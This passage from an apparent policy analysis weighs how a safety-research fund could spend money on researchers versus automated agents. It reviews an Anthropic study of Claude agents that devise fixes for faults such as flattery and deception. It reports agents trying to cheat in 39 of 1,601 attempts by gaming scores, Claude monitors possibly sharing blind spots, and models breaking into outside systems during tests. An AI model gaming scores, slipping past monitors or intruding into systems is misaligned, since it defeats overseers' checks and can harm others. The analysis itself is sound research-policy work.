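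There may not be enough researchers either. The net addition of £40 million in the example would pay for about 114 people, but the specialised groups that evaluate frontier AI employ only a few hundred. Hiring that many at once would mostly move people from one group to another. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly and propose accreditation to maintain quality. In its first years, a fund might do more good by training researchers than by giving large grants to established groups. Even spending on training could replace existing funding, since Anthropic already runs a fellowship programme for safety researchers.

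Successful safety research can have another drawback if it makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers, came partly from work on making AI follow human wishes. It also helped turn language models into products that people would pay for. In Gan's model, a regulator that fixes the share of computing power for safety before knowing how well the research works loses little, unless the research also advances capability. A committee should therefore ask whether a project would help developers build more powerful models sooner. But it should not reject every project that might, because developers are more likely to adopt a safety method that also improves their products.

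### Automated safety researchers

AI agents may ease the shortage of people. In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. Five agents, each running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours to search for ways to correct each of ten common faults in AI models, including flattery, deception and obedience to disguised harmful requests.

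Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short description of it before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results and tried again.

The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed. For example, training that raised a model's score from 60 to 80 out of 100 closed half of the gap. Chen and colleagues set the whole score to zero if the model failed to improve on even one benchmark, so an agent could not win on one easy test alone.

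The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. Their top methods also beat the untrained models on ten further benchmarks the agents had not seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents also had roughly 150 attempts at each fault, and the best of 150 noisy scores probably reflects some luck.

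One of Anthropic's comparisons makes the agents' advantage over human researchers look larger than it was. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap across several runs, while the ideas of six human researchers closed an average of 20 percent. But the agents' average includes only the winning methods, while the human average includes every idea, good or bad. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human idea.

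The methods that produced these improvements may also have weakened the models' general abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly did so, but their test could detect only large losses. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and the winning methods still passed. A developer might not accept a model that was more honest but noticeably worse at doing what customers asked.

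Monitoring found attempts to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly by agents that retrained the same model to get a better score by chance. None of these became a reported result, though better-hidden cheating might have escaped notice. All the researchers' checks for cheating used Claude, and Claude models also conducted and judged some of the final safety tests. If those models share a blind spot, the agents and their judges could miss the same fault. An independent fund should repeat the work with another developer's models and have people examine a sample.

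### Spending on computers or on people

The agents cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. If renting a chip costs $4 an hour, the half-hour training runs for 150 methods would add $300. The total of $1,260 is close to the $1,200 cost of one human researcher for eight hours, although it leaves out the checking and final tests.

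This favours spending more on computing to work on faults that researchers can already measure. Such spending would also reduce the problem of rising pay, since a fund can pay for a thousand more agents without bidding researchers away from another group. Anthropic has released the software that runs its agents, so outsiders need not build their own. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent, released earlier, that reduces safety faults with little human help.

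But an agent needs a reliable score to improve, and nobody can write a benchmark for a fault that nobody has noticed. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic found that its pre-release checks had not revealed such serious misalignment. People would still have to look for unexpected behaviour, design tests and judge whether a higher score means a safer model. Human direction may matter less once the tests exist. In 30 runs, the agents did no better starting from a human researcher's idea than from their own.

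Automation would also make a fund more dependent on the companies it studies. If the fund spent £30 million of its £100 million on the developers' models, the developers would get that much of the levy back as sales. A developer could raise its prices, withdraw a model halfway through a study or block requests that resemble an attack, even when a researcher needs them to test a safeguard. The fund could reduce this risk by using several suppliers and doing some work on open models, even if those models were worse at research.

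Outsiders could not have done the most realistic part of Anthropic's study alone. Researchers asked the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 to correct faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual safety training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. An outside group with the same software and £10 million could not repeat this without a copy of the unreleased model.

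Cheap automation also changes which research would happen only with a fund. If a developer can reduce flattery or data leaks for a few thousand dollars, it has a strong incentive to do so itself. A fund would add more by paying people to find faults that have no benchmark, and then publishing tests that every developer's agents could use.
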